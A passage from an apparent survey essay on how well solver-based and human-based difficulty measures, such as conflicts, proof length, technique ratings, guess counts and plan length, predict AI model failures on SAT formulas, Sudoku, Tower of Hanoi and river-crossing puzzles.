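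Verma first ran the solver Glucose on ten formulas of each kind at six sizes. The table gives the median number of conflicts. The ladder formulas have about two fewer variables than the sizes shown.

| Variables | Expander | Ladder | Expander ÷ ladder | Random UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 9.3 | 16.5 |
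| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 30.4 | 25.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 47.4 | 43.5 |

The ratio at 60 variables is 51 when calculated from means instead of medians. The random UNSAT formulas have a density of about 6, more than twice that of the expanders, but they are the easiest UNSAT family for the solver. The number of conflicts on pigeonhole formulas rose from 7 with three holes to 7,100 with seven.

The difference between expanders and ladders also appeared, in the same direction, with five more CDCL solvers at the larger sizes. Across all six solvers, the mean ratio ranged from 7 to 31 at 36 variables and from 32 to 227 at 60 variables, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the solver.

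Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 then judged 243 formulas each: 60 expanders, 60 ladders, 60 random UNSAT formulas, 60 random satisfiable formulas with a density of about 3, and 3 pigeonhole formulas. Each prompt gave the formula in the number format that solvers read and asked for a verdict of SAT or UNSAT. A reply without a readable verdict counted as wrong. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results.

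Verma set the conditions for success in advance. At least two of the three models had to be more accurate on ladders than on expanders by 20 points or more, with a statistically significant difference. Accuracy also had to fall significantly as solver conflicts rose across all families. Verma would reject the prediction if the gap was under 10 points. Verma discloses that the program that applied these rules departed from them slightly. It used only UNSAT formulas to test the link between accuracy and conflicts, and it checked the direction of the link but not its significance. Verma acknowledges having no proof that the rules came before the results, and so doesn't call them a preregistration.

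### What the models answered

| Family | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | SAT | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder | UNSAT | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | UNSAT | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, density 6 | UNSAT | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | UNSAT | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander | | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

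Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on ladders, as the solver results predict, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. The gap was significant for Llama 3.3 (p = 0.015) and Llama 4 (p < 0.001), but not quite for Mistral (p = 0.06). Pooling the three models gives a gap of only +1.7 points (p = 0.74), and adding the fourth model raises it to +2.5.

Across all the UNSAT formulas, the models were slightly more likely to answer correctly when the solver hit more conflicts. The pooled correlation was +0.15, and each model's own correlation was also positive (+0.03, +0.28 and +0.16). No model met all the conditions. Verma concludes that, for these models and formulas, neither clause density nor solver conflicts reliably predict accuracy.

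### A small gap at the sizes tested

The models were tested on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy on larger ones approached a floor. Up to 24 variables, the solver's median on expanders was only about 3.5 times its median on ladders. The fifty-fold gap was measured on formulas with 60 variables, which were not part of the accuracy test. Verma reports the other five solvers' ratios only from 36 variables upwards, so they don't cover the tested sizes either.

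The 3.5-fold difference from changing the graph is nearly as large as the effect of doubling an expander formula from 12 to 24 variables, which raises the solver's median about fourfold. But a model could easily be insensitive to a difference between 33 and 113 conflicts and still fail when the difference is between 117 and 5,550. The exponential bounds describe how proof length grows, so they give little information about formulas this small.

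The sample was also too small to detect moderate effects in a single model. With 60 formulas per family and accuracy around 35%, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 points. The 95% interval around the pooled gap runs from roughly −8 to +12 points. But the small sample doesn't explain why the models disagreed, because the 52-point difference between Llama 3.3's gap and Llama 4's is far larger than chance would normally produce.

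The p-values may still be too low. All ladder formulas of the same size have the same graph and differ only in which vertices require an odd number. If a model tends to give the same answer to text that looks like a ladder formula, 60 ladder formulas will provide less evidence than 60 independent formulas.

### Verdicts without proofs

Both Tseitin families contain only UNSAT formulas, so a model's accuracy on them is the share of formulas it labels "UNSAT". A model could produce a 20-point gap by guessing "UNSAT" more often for one kind of text than for another.

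Llama 4's answers to the random formulas suggest that guessing was common. It got every satisfiable formula right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, so it answered "SAT" to practically all 120. Llama3-70B shows the same bias in *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), where it wrongly answered "SAT" on 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas at the hardest levels. Mistral scored low on the satisfiable formulas because it gave no verdict on 58% of them.

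The length of the replies also suggests that the models did little searching. Llama 3.3 typically wrote about 555 tokens on an expander formula. Glucose needed 113 conflicts at 24 variables, so a reply of that length has about five tokens per conflict, far too few to write out a search. If the models weren't searching, a longer search can't explain their failures.

Pairing each UNSAT formula with a satisfiable twin would give a much better test. Changing the requirement at one vertex of an UNSAT Tseitin formula makes the total even and the formula satisfiable. Only some negations in that vertex's clauses change, so the graph, the number of clauses and the prompt length stay almost exactly the same. An experimenter could give credit only when the model judges both twins correctly. Always answering "SAT" or always answering "UNSAT" would then score zero, and random guessing would score 25%.

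Asking for proofs would be stricter still. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, have models write proofs in a simple formal language and use a program to check every step. They found that models often write faulty steps that the models reject when shown the same steps in isolation. For Tseitin formulas, however, a resolution proof is longer for an expander than for a ladder, so a model might fail on the expander simply because it had more to write. Both proofs could be short in a proof language that allowed adding up parities directly.

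### Differences in length

Verma's two families differ slightly in size. The largest expander formulas have 30 variables, 80 clauses and 240 literals. The corresponding ladder formulas have 28 variables, 72 clauses and 208 literals, because the four corners of a ladder have only two edges each. The shorter text may have helped Llama 3.3 and Mistral on ladders, but it can't explain why Llama 4 did worse on them.

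The random UNSAT formulas differ much more in size. At 30 variables and a density of 6, they have about 180 clauses, so their prompts are more than twice as long as the expander prompts. They are also the easiest UNSAT formulas for the solver, and two of the three models did worst on them. This probably accounts for much of the positive correlation between conflicts and correct answers. The family with the fewest conflicts also has the longest prompts, which is the pooling problem again. Verma treats the ladder–expander comparison as the main result, and it is the more informative of the two comparisons.

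Chew and colleagues studied formulas of identical size whose shortest refutations differ greatly in length. Each formula states that the number of true variables in a list of n is both even and odd. The two statements each build up the total one variable at a time. The shortest refutation is short if both go through the list in the same order, but almost certain to be exponentially long for large n if the second goes through it in a random order. Both versions have 3n − 6 variables and 8(n − 2) clauses of three literals each, so a list of 22 variables gives 60 variables and 160 clauses either way.

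In practice, CDCL solvers began to time out on the random-order version at around n = 50. Tests on AI models would need to rename the variables and shuffle the clauses in both versions. Otherwise, a model might detect that the two statements in the easy version follow the same order.

### Relabelled pigeonholes

Verma's relabelling experiment shows how much such surface details can matter. Verma took five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes don't affect the length or width of the shortest refutation, since every step of the original proof still works under the new names.

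Llama 3.3 judged all five original formulas correctly but only about 7% of the altered versions. Its accuracy fell by at least 87 percentage points on each formula. Llama 4 got all five originals wrong and about 7% of the altered versions right, all of them versions of the smallest formula.

One explanation is that Llama 3.3 recognised the standard layout of a famous UNSAT formula. To check this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas and compared them with random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. Llama 3.3 wrongly answered "UNSAT" on 19% of the lookalikes and 2% of the random formulas. For Llama 4, the difference was only 2 points. Recognition may explain part of Llama 3.3's behaviour, but the effect fell short of Verma's threshold, which was a 25-point difference in at least two models.

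With only five formulas, a standard two-sided test gives p = 0.06 even when all five change in the same direction. Still, the average fall of 93 points, with no change in size or shortest proof, is larger than any gap between ladders and expanders in the main experiment. Verma didn't repeat the relabelling on the Tseitin formulas, so part of the disagreement between models there could come from how the formulas were written out.

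### Tokens spent

A model might write longer replies for formulas with long proofs even if its verdicts are no better than guesses. Verma tested this by counting the tokens in each reply, and recorded the plan before collecting these results.

None of the three models wrote more tokens for expanders than for ladders. Llama 3.3's medians were 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, while Llama 4's were 1,222.5 and 1,387. Mistral showed no significant difference. Within families, 8 of the 12 correlations between tokens and solver conflicts were between -0.3 and 0.3.

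Verma also tested a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. It used more tokens on ladders, which were easier for the solver, than on expanders (medians of 9,998 and 8,385, p = 0.02 after correcting for two tests). These medians exclude replies that reached the limit, so they understate how much the model would have written without one. On the random UNSAT formulas, all 28 replies that contained a verdict reached the limit, and only 3.6% of those verdicts were correct. These formulas are the easiest UNSAT formulas for Glucose, but they also have the longest prompts.

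In a second run, Verma doubled the limit and used larger formulas, with 183 to 11,579 conflicts on the expanders. The median token count was now higher on expanders (19,976) than on ladders (17,889), as expected from solver difficulty, but with 24 formulas in each group the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Within families, however, every correlation that Verma could calculate after adjusting for formula length was negative, the opposite of what solver difficulty would predict. This is the only part of the study that tests a model on formulas with very different solver difficulty.

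### How the two studies fit together

Jiang and Cai found that models can do much better on one Tseitin family than on another with the same number of clauses. In Verma's results, each model's accuracy differed by 17 to 32 points between two families of nearly equal size. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) also found differences between families of 2-SAT formulas with size held fixed. Size alone therefore doesn't fully indicate how hard a formula is for these models.

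Jiang and Cai propose that proof length explains the failures that formula size does not, but Verma's data count against this in the cases tested. If longer proofs caused the failures, the models should at least find the same family harder. Llama 4 did worse on the family that the other two models found easier, and its gap between the families was larger than either of theirs. A formula's appearance, combined with each model's preference for one answer, would explain both studies' results at least as well.

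The negative result applies to models well behind the strongest of 2026, giving short verdicts on formulas with up to 30 variables. For such models, labeling a benchmark's difficulty by solver conflicts instead of clause counts would not make the labels more reliable. On 60-variable formulas, the difference in solver effort is more than ten times as large, and Verma's accuracy results can't predict how a model able to work through them would do.

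## Sudoku: number of givens, required techniques and backtracks

Sudoku avoids some of the problems that make the experiments on formulas hard to interpret. Every ordinary grid has 81 cells, so a tester can give a model two puzzles as strings of the same length. Every proper puzzle has one solution, and the tester can ask for the whole grid, so a model gains nothing from a bias towards answering "SAT" or "UNSAT". The generator setting closest to size is the number of givens. The two main alternatives for predicting failure are the hardest technique a puzzle requires and the number of guesses a fast solver makes.

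### How a technique rating works

A rating program solves a puzzle roughly as a careful person would. It has a set of rules, each scored by difficulty, and at every step it applies the easiest rule that makes progress. The puzzle's rating is the score of the hardest rule the program used. One such program, Sudoku Explainer, has more than 20 rules. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) lists the scores of the eight simplest, including 1.2 for a hidden single and 2.3 for a naked single.

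The top three rows of a grid are enough to show the procedure. Suppose column 9 also contains 4, 5 and 6 further down, and no rule scoring below 2.3 makes progress anywhere in the grid.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | · | 3 | · | · | 7 | · | · |
| B | · | · | · | · | 9 | · | · | · | · |
| C | 5 | 6 | · | · | · | · | · | 8 | · |

Cell A9 shares its row with 1, 2, 3 and 7, its column with 4, 5 and 6, and its block with 8. Only 9 is left, so the program fills it in as a naked single, which scores 2.3.

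The program then returns to the top of the list and looks for hidden singles. The left-hand block still needs a 9. Rows A and B now both have one, so the 9 must go in row C, where C3 is the block's only empty cell. This hidden single scores 1.2. The rating after two steps is the larger score, 2.3, and later steps can raise it but not lower it. If A9 had been a given, the program could have filled C3 immediately, with a rating of 1.2 at that point.

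A computer can check for either kind of single almost instantly, so the gap between 1.2 and 2.3 reflects how hard the program's author thinks each is for people. According to Pelánek, developers usually set these scores from personal experience and common knowledge. The same techniques may not be easy for a language model that reads the grid as a line of 81 characters.

### Counting guesses instead

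Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a fast Sudoku solver, had to guess and backtrack. Tdoku uses propositional logic to avoid unnecessary guesses. A solver like this can fill A9 and C3 without guessing, so neither step would add to the count.

The hardest step in a puzzle sets its technique rating, so one difficult step gives an otherwise easy puzzle the same rating as ten such steps would. A guess count adds up the failed branches but leaves out everything the solver can deduce. All puzzles that tdoku finishes by deduction therefore get a count of zero, even if people find some of them much harder than others. Conversely, Watanabe's puzzle took his program about 100,000 search nodes, but people can solve it easily by hand.

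Guess counts also depend on the solver and the formulation, so Wang and colleagues' figures describe tdoku's search in particular.

### What predicts human solving times

Pelánek compared several measures with the times people took to solve puzzles on two Sudoku websites. He had 1,089 puzzles from fed-sudoku.eu, with an average of 131 solvers each, and 731 from sudoku.org.uk, with about 1,300 solvers each. He left out data from the second site's first 600 days because its users were still getting faster. The average solving time was 8 minutes on the first site and 23 on the second.

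The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with a puzzle's mean solving time.

| Measure | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking steps | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of givens | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Available moves per step | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Steps needed to refute wrong digits | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Hardest technique (Sudoku Explainer) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Four measures combined | 0.84 | 0.95 |

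The hardest technique a puzzle requires accounts for 49% of the variance in solving time on the first site and 74% on the second. The number of givens accounts for only 6% and 7%. Pelánek warns against comparing the two sites' figures directly, since the second site probably has a wider range of difficulty, which raises every correlation.

These correlations pool puzzles with different numbers of givens, but differences in givens can't explain the result. From the figures above, the partial correlation controlling for givens must be at least about 0.67 on the first site and 0.85 on the second, however closely givens and techniques are related. Adding a technique rating to the number of givens therefore greatly improves predictions of how hard people find a puzzle.

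The backtracking count did worse than the number of givens. It came from an ordinary backtracking search, whose length depends heavily on the order of its guesses, so a count from tdoku might do better. But tdoku's count would be zero for many of the puzzles on these websites, since, as Pelánek notes, most published puzzles ranked as easy or mild need only naked and hidden singles.

Solving times are also a better test of a difficulty measure than websites' difficulty labels. Computer programs rate nearly all published puzzles, so a measure that agrees with the labels may only match another program's ratings. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan, 2025) tested two measures against the labels on five websites and found strong correlations on four. These correlations help translate one site's "hard" into another's, but they are weak evidence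 of how hard the puzzles are to solve.

### Pelánek's two sources of difficulty

Pelánek concludes that a Sudoku can be hard because its individual steps are hard or because few steps are available at any one time. Technique ratings measure only how hard the individual steps are.

To measure the difficulty of steps without hand-set scores, he wrote a simple model of a human solver. It fills in naked and hidden singles in random order until none are left. Then, for each empty cell, it tries every wrong digit and counts the singles it must fill in before reaching a contradiction. Suppose a cell could hold 2, 5 or 8 and the right digit is 5. If refuting 2 takes three steps and refuting 8 takes seven, the cell scores 10. The model fills in the cell with the lowest score and continues. The puzzle's difficulty is the sum of these scores, averaged over 30 runs.

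This sum predicted solving times nearly as well as Sudoku Explainer did, even though the model uses only two techniques. Pelánek assumes that many advanced techniques are shortcuts for this kind of "what if" reasoning. The sum also reflects how many steps it takes to refute a wrong guess, which a guess count leaves out. Two puzzles may each require refuting one wrong guess, but the contradiction may appear after three steps in one and after thirty in the other. A language model that writes out its reasoning would have to get ten times as many steps right to refute the guess in the second puzzle. I therefore expect the length of dead ends to predict a language model's errors better than the number of dead ends does, though the studies of AI systems described below don't report length.

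Pelánek measured the second source of difficulty by counting how many cells his model could fill in with a single at each step. A person will probably find one of these cells quickly if there are ten, but may search the grid for a long time if there are only two. Among puzzles that need only singles, the average count over roughly the first 25 steps had a correlation of 0.74 with solving time on the first site and 0.80 on the second. Some of these puzzles took people more than twice as long as others, and technique ratings and guess counts can explain little of that difference.

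His model also predicted the order in which people fill in the cells. On 15 puzzles with records of every move, the correlation between the predicted order and the human order was mostly between 0.85 and 0.95.

For puzzles with no agreed list of human techniques, Pelánek tried removing 45 randomly chosen rules, each requiring two cells to differ, and counting the cells that still had the same value in every solution. More cells stayed fixed in easy Sudokus. The count's correlations with solving time were 0.56 and 0.61, well above those for givens or backtracking. On 45 Nurikabe puzzles, which have less obvious solving techniques, this kind of measure had a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for one that imitated human deduction.

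### Equal givens, different techniques

*Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a within-size comparison for AI systems. It uses an existing split of a public collection of about three million Sudokus. A fixed set of seven logical techniques is enough to solve the puzzles in the standard part but not those in the hard part. The average number of givens is almost the same in the two parts, 24.2 and 24.5, and the inputs are equally long because each puzzle is a sequence of 81 symbols.

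The table gives the share of puzzles each model filled in without errors. The models are small networks trained on Sudoku, with 6 to 42 million parameters. The first writes its answer one symbol at a time. The others are *diffusion models*, which start from a blank or random answer and improve it over several passes.

| Model | Seven techniques suffice | Other techniques needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, learned filling order | 87.2% | 32.6% |
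| Masked diffusion, no chosen order | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Masked diffusion, clearest cells first | 89.5% | 49.9% |
| CCDD | 94.7% | 70.7% |
| HC-DLM (Ren and colleagues' model) | 94.2% | 72.4% |

Every model did worse on puzzles that the seven techniques weren't enough to solve. HC-DLM failed on 5.8% of the standard puzzles and 27.6% of the hard ones. With about 100,000 test puzzles in each part, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The number of givens and the length of the input don't explain them either.

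However, these results might be explained by familiarity. The models were trained on 1.8 million puzzles from the standard part and none from the hard part, so the hard puzzles were unfamiliar as well as more difficult. Ren and colleagues describe the hard part as out of distribution. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train a new model on equal numbers of both kinds and test it on held-out puzzles. If the gap remained, required techniques would be a much more convincing explanation.

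The two masked-diffusion rows show that accuracy also depends on the order in which a model fills in cells. Both rows use the same type of model with the same number of parameters, but different rules for choosing which cells to fill first. The better rule picks cells where the most likely digit is furthest ahead of the second most likely. On the standard puzzles, the choice of rule changes accuracy by 83 points, far more than the difference between the two kinds of puzzle does for any model. This fits Pelánek's point that a puzzle's difficulty depends on which moves are available at each step, as well as on how hard each move is. A model that fills in a cell before the grid determines its value can fail even when every step in a sensible order is easy.

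### Sudoku-Extreme and the number of givens

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, because they considered the usual collections too easy. Elementary techniques can solve every puzzle in the collection researchers use most. Another popular collection contains only puzzles with 17 givens, the fewest that a Sudoku with a unique solution can have. Seventeen givens can determine the whole grid only if each adds information that the others don't, and Wang and colleagues say this arrangement often leaves many direct routes to the solution, even though these puzzles should be the hardest by the usual labels.

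The pool of puzzles behind Sudoku-Extreme combines about 1.15 million from easy sources with 3.1 million from collections that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. The solver Tdoku makes an average of 22 guesses per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, but the number varies widely, since about 27% of the pool comes from the easy sources. If those puzzles need almost no guesses and the benchmark has the same mix as the pool, the rest average about 30.

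Davis, Haller and colleagues tested several small models trained on the benchmark's 1,000 training puzzles. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), they report these results:

| Model | Parameters | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 27 million | 55.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 79.5% |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | 5 million | 99.8% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer, 1,000 search rounds | 0.8 million | 99.988% |
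| Lattice Deduction Transformer, 10,000 search rounds | 0.8 million | 99.999% |

Wang and colleagues, who developed the HRM, describe its accuracy as nearly perfect, but they are referring to a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. The figure for Equilibrium Reasoners comes from its developers, and Davis and colleagues did not rerun it.

The weaker models would be more useful for testing a hardness measure, because the HRM failed on nearly half the test puzzles. An experimenter could run tdoku on each puzzle and check whether the ones the HRM failed needed more guesses than the ones it solved. The comparison should use puzzles with equal numbers of givens, although the 17-given puzzles suggest that the number of givens wouldn't explain much. One hint of what the experiment might show comes from Wang and colleagues, who say that an ordinary transformer, trained on the 3.8 million puzzles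 to write down the answer directly, could solve some of the easy puzzles. It reached only 16.9%, which is smaller than the share of easy puzzles in the collection.

### A trained model that also guesses

The Lattice Deduction Transformer works much like a classical solver, except that it learns to make deductions instead of following programmed rules. It keeps a list of possible digits for every cell. At each step, a neural network removes the digits it predicts are impossible. If the puzzle is still unfinished and the network detects no contradiction, the program picks a random unfinished cell and assigns it the digit the network rates most likely. Many attempts run in parallel, and an attempt that reaches a contradiction starts again from the original puzzle. If all attempts run out of time, the model gives no answer.

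The network gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million puzzle evaluations. This accuracy came from training, since the design does not guarantee that the network removes only impossible digits.

Training also reduced search. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training steps, the median number of consecutive network runs per solved puzzle fell from 1,142 to 162. The share of puzzles that the model solved with its first deduction step, before any guessing, rose from 2.5% to 10.9%. Tdoku's guess counts for these puzzles would not have changed, so the amount of guessing a puzzle needs can differ between AI models, as it does between classical solvers.

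For models that solve nearly every puzzle, the number of network runs would be a better outcome to study than failure. If tdoku's guess count predicted the number of runs among puzzles with the same number of givens, the same puzzles would be hard for both systems. A strong correlation wouldn't be surprising, because both alternate between deduction and guessing. It would provide little evidence about a language model that reasons in text.

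### General language models

Language models without special training on Sudoku have improved greatly on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the leading reasoning models they tested solved none of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Davis and colleagues found that the frontier models of 2026 scored 44% to 68% without worked examples in the prompt. The best small networks, which only solve Sudoku, still score far higher.

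We can't tell from a score of 44% or 68% how much a puzzle's difficulty affects accuracy. If the language models saw the same mix of sources and solved all the easy puzzles, their accuracy on the hard ones would be 23% to 56%. If they also failed on some easy puzzles, the gap between the two groups would be smaller. Accuracy broken down by guess count would show the size of the gap.

Davis and colleagues also created *snowflake Sudokus*, made of connected hexagons with six cells each. The cells in a hexagon must all differ, and so must the six cells around any point where three hexagons meet. They kept only puzzles that naked and hidden singles can't solve, and frontier language models still solved 96% to 100% of them. Requiring techniques beyond singles is therefore not enough to make a puzzle hard for these models. But the puzzles are smaller than ordinary Sudokus. Those with four to eight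 hexagons have 24 to 48 cells, and each cell has six possible digits instead of nine, so the comparison with Sudoku-Extreme can't separate the effect of size from the effect of harder deductions.

### Bad results on puzzles that need few guesses

Wang and colleagues compare their average of 22 guesses with an average of 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench. Language models also did very badly on Sudoku-Bench in 2025, which seems to suggest that guess counts have little to do with their failures. But the guess count and the accuracy scores may not describe the same puzzles.

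*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 puzzles. Twenty are ordinary Sudokus from the Japanese puzzle company Nikoli. The other 80 are variants with extra rules, such as that the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit at its base. Many variants start with no digits. The benchmark also comes with a second set of 100 puzzles, all ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, which includes those 20. Wang and colleagues don't say which puzzles they measured, but Tdoku is a solver for ordinary Sudoku, so the 0.45 probably covers only Nikoli's puzzles.

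The results can still say something about those puzzles. Seely and colleagues gave accuracy by grid size, for models answering in a single reply without tools:

| Model | 4×4 (15 puzzles) | 6×6 (15) | 9×9 (70) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 73.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The 20 ordinary Sudokus are all among the 70 9×9 puzzles. Only o3-mini-high solved any puzzles of that size, and it solved two (2.9%). It therefore failed on at least 18 of the 20 ordinary Sudokus, and every other model failed on all of them. If these puzzles are typical of the ones Wang and colleagues measured, tdoku would solve most of them without guessing, because an average of 0.45 guesses per puzzle means that at least 55% need none.

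The language models of 2025 therefore failed on ordinary Sudokus that probably required little or no guessing. Even when a puzzle requires few guesses, a model has to track the possible digits in dozens of cells and make a long series of deductions without a mistake. But the results don't show that guessing is irrelevant, because models failed on nearly every 9×9 puzzle in both benchmarks, leaving almost no successes to compare. Newer models that solve about half of Sudoku-Extreme would give a much better test of whether guessing matters.

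Grid size was a strong predictor of accuracy across Sudoku-Bench as a whole. The best model's accuracy fell from 73.3% on 4×4 grids to 2.9% on 9×9 grids. Other properties change along with size, however, because Sudoku-Bench aimed for a steady increase in complexity and chose its 4×4 puzzles partly to suit small models.

Technique ratings can also miss deductions that a variant requires. In *Ascension*, the grid starts empty, and the solver has to notice that five circled cells must contain increasing digits. An expert found this starting point in about four and a half minutes. The language models never found it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried out possibilities instead. The deduction follows from the way this puzzle combines its rules, so a fixed list of techniques wouldn't contain it.

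### Generating puzzles for a chosen technique

To compare techniques fairly, an experimenter needs many puzzles with the same number of givens but different ratings. Existing collections may contain too few. For example, only 6.5% of the six-by-six Sudokus described at the start rated above medium. A generator that controls the required technique directly would help.

*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) describes such a generator for Sudoku and three other number puzzles. It arranges solving techniques in a hierarchy, with harder ones building on simpler ones. A *naked pair*, for example, is two cells in the same row, column or block that can each hold only the same two digits. The solver can then remove those digits from the rest of that row, column or block. An *X-wing* occurs when a digit has only two possible places in each of two rows, and those places are in the same two columns.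 The digit must be in a different column in each row, so it can't appear anywhere else in either column.

Like the generators described at the start, this one removes clues one at a time as long as the solution stays unique. It also requires that a solver limited to techniques up to the target level can still finish the puzzle. If all of those techniques are valid without assuming a unique solution, this requirement makes the uniqueness check redundant.

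The limited solver ensures that a puzzle isn't too hard for the target level, but the puzzle can still be too easy. If the target is an X-wing and the finished puzzle needs only singles, the limited solver can solve it, so the puzzle passes with the wrong label. The loop removes as many clues as it can, which makes this less likely but still possible. Shahid and Rothe say that each finished template records the minimal set of techniques it requires, but their pseudocode contains no step that determines this set.

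To fix the problem, the generator could run the limited solver again without the X-wing and keep the puzzle only if the solver gets stuck. It would also need to control the number of givens, because puzzles with a stricter limit on techniques will tend to keep more givens.

ClassicLogic also shows its puzzles as images of handwritten digits, which adds a source of failure unrelated to logic. If a model reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time, it will misread at least one digit in about 12% of puzzles with 25 givens. One misread digit can make a puzzle unsolvable, whatever technique it requires. Giving the same grids as text would remove these errors and make any effect of technique easier to detect.

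## Length of the shortest deduction, plan or solution

A finished Sudoku always has 81 digits, so the length of the answer can't explain why one grid is harder than another. In many other puzzles the answer may be short or very long, and benchmarks often use its length as a difficulty label. "Length" can mean any of these:

- *deduction length*, the fewest steps that derive the answer from the premises (resolution proof length is one version)
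- *plan length*, the fewest moves that take a puzzle from its start to its goal
- *search size*, the number of positions or partial proofs that a program examines before it finds a deduction or a plan

For a given definition of a step, the length of the shortest deduction or plan depends only on the puzzle instance, while the size of a search also depends on the solver. A model asked to write out a plan must produce at least as many moves as the shortest plan contains, but it doesn't need to search if it can already choose each move correctly.

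### Tower of Hanoi and river crossing

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest plan for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. A simple rule produces that plan. The solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction, and makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone on every even-numbered move.

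In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and two seats, the shortest plan has 11 crossings. There are 21 possible loads for the first trip, but only nine obey this rule, and three of those can only be followed by a return to the start. After the fifth crossing, two pairs are on the far bank and one pair has to go back, so a solver that always chooses visible progress gets stuck there.

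Breadth-first search examines every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on, so it has to examine every position closer to the start than the goal before it reaches the goal.

| Puzzle | Plan length | Positions closer than the goal | Search with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 7 | 19 | none |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 211 | none |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 58,025 | none |
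| River crossing, 3 pairs, 2 seats | 11 | 36 | no equally simple rule |

How much search a puzzle needs depends on what the solver already knows. A program that doesn't know the rule for solving Hanoi searches far more on five disks than on river crossing with three pairs. People often describe Hanoi as a long puzzle that needs no search and river crossing as a short one that needs a lot, but that is true only for a solver that knows the Hanoi rule. A model that had memorised the 11 crossings wouldn't need to search for them either, so the size of a planner's search may be a poor guide to how much a model searches.

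### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) started an argument about this with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes, including Tower of Hanoi and river crossing, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had tokens left.

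Plan length did not predict which puzzle a model would fail first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. The result would also make sense if river crossing requires more search than Hanoi. When Shojaee and colleagues put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Search can't easily explain that failure, because the models only had to carry out the algorithm.

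Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the large Hanoi puzzles tested how much a model can write. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well. A correct program shows that a model can express the rule, but not that it can apply the rule thousands of times without error.

The length of the move list alone can't explain failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with ten disks or fewer, unless a model also uses many tokens to discuss each move. If each move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model writes the list once while reasoning and again in its answer.

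Lawsen's other objection was that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and three seats have no solution, and he was right. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent. With six pairs, the first trip that splits up the agents leaves at least three pairs on the starting bank. The return trip either undoes the split or brings back one pair, leaving at least four pairs there. The next trip can take only one pair, because taking all the remaining agents would need at least four seats, so the group can never finish. With five pairs, the first split can leave two pairs behind, the return trip brings that to three, and the three agents can then leave together.

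An impossible instance has no plan length, but the generator still gives it a size label. Running a planner would have shown at once that the instance was impossible. A river-crossing puzzle with six pairs has only 190 safe ways to divide everyone between the banks, or 380 counting the position of the boat, so a program can check them all in a fraction of a second.

### Nine puzzles at rising levels

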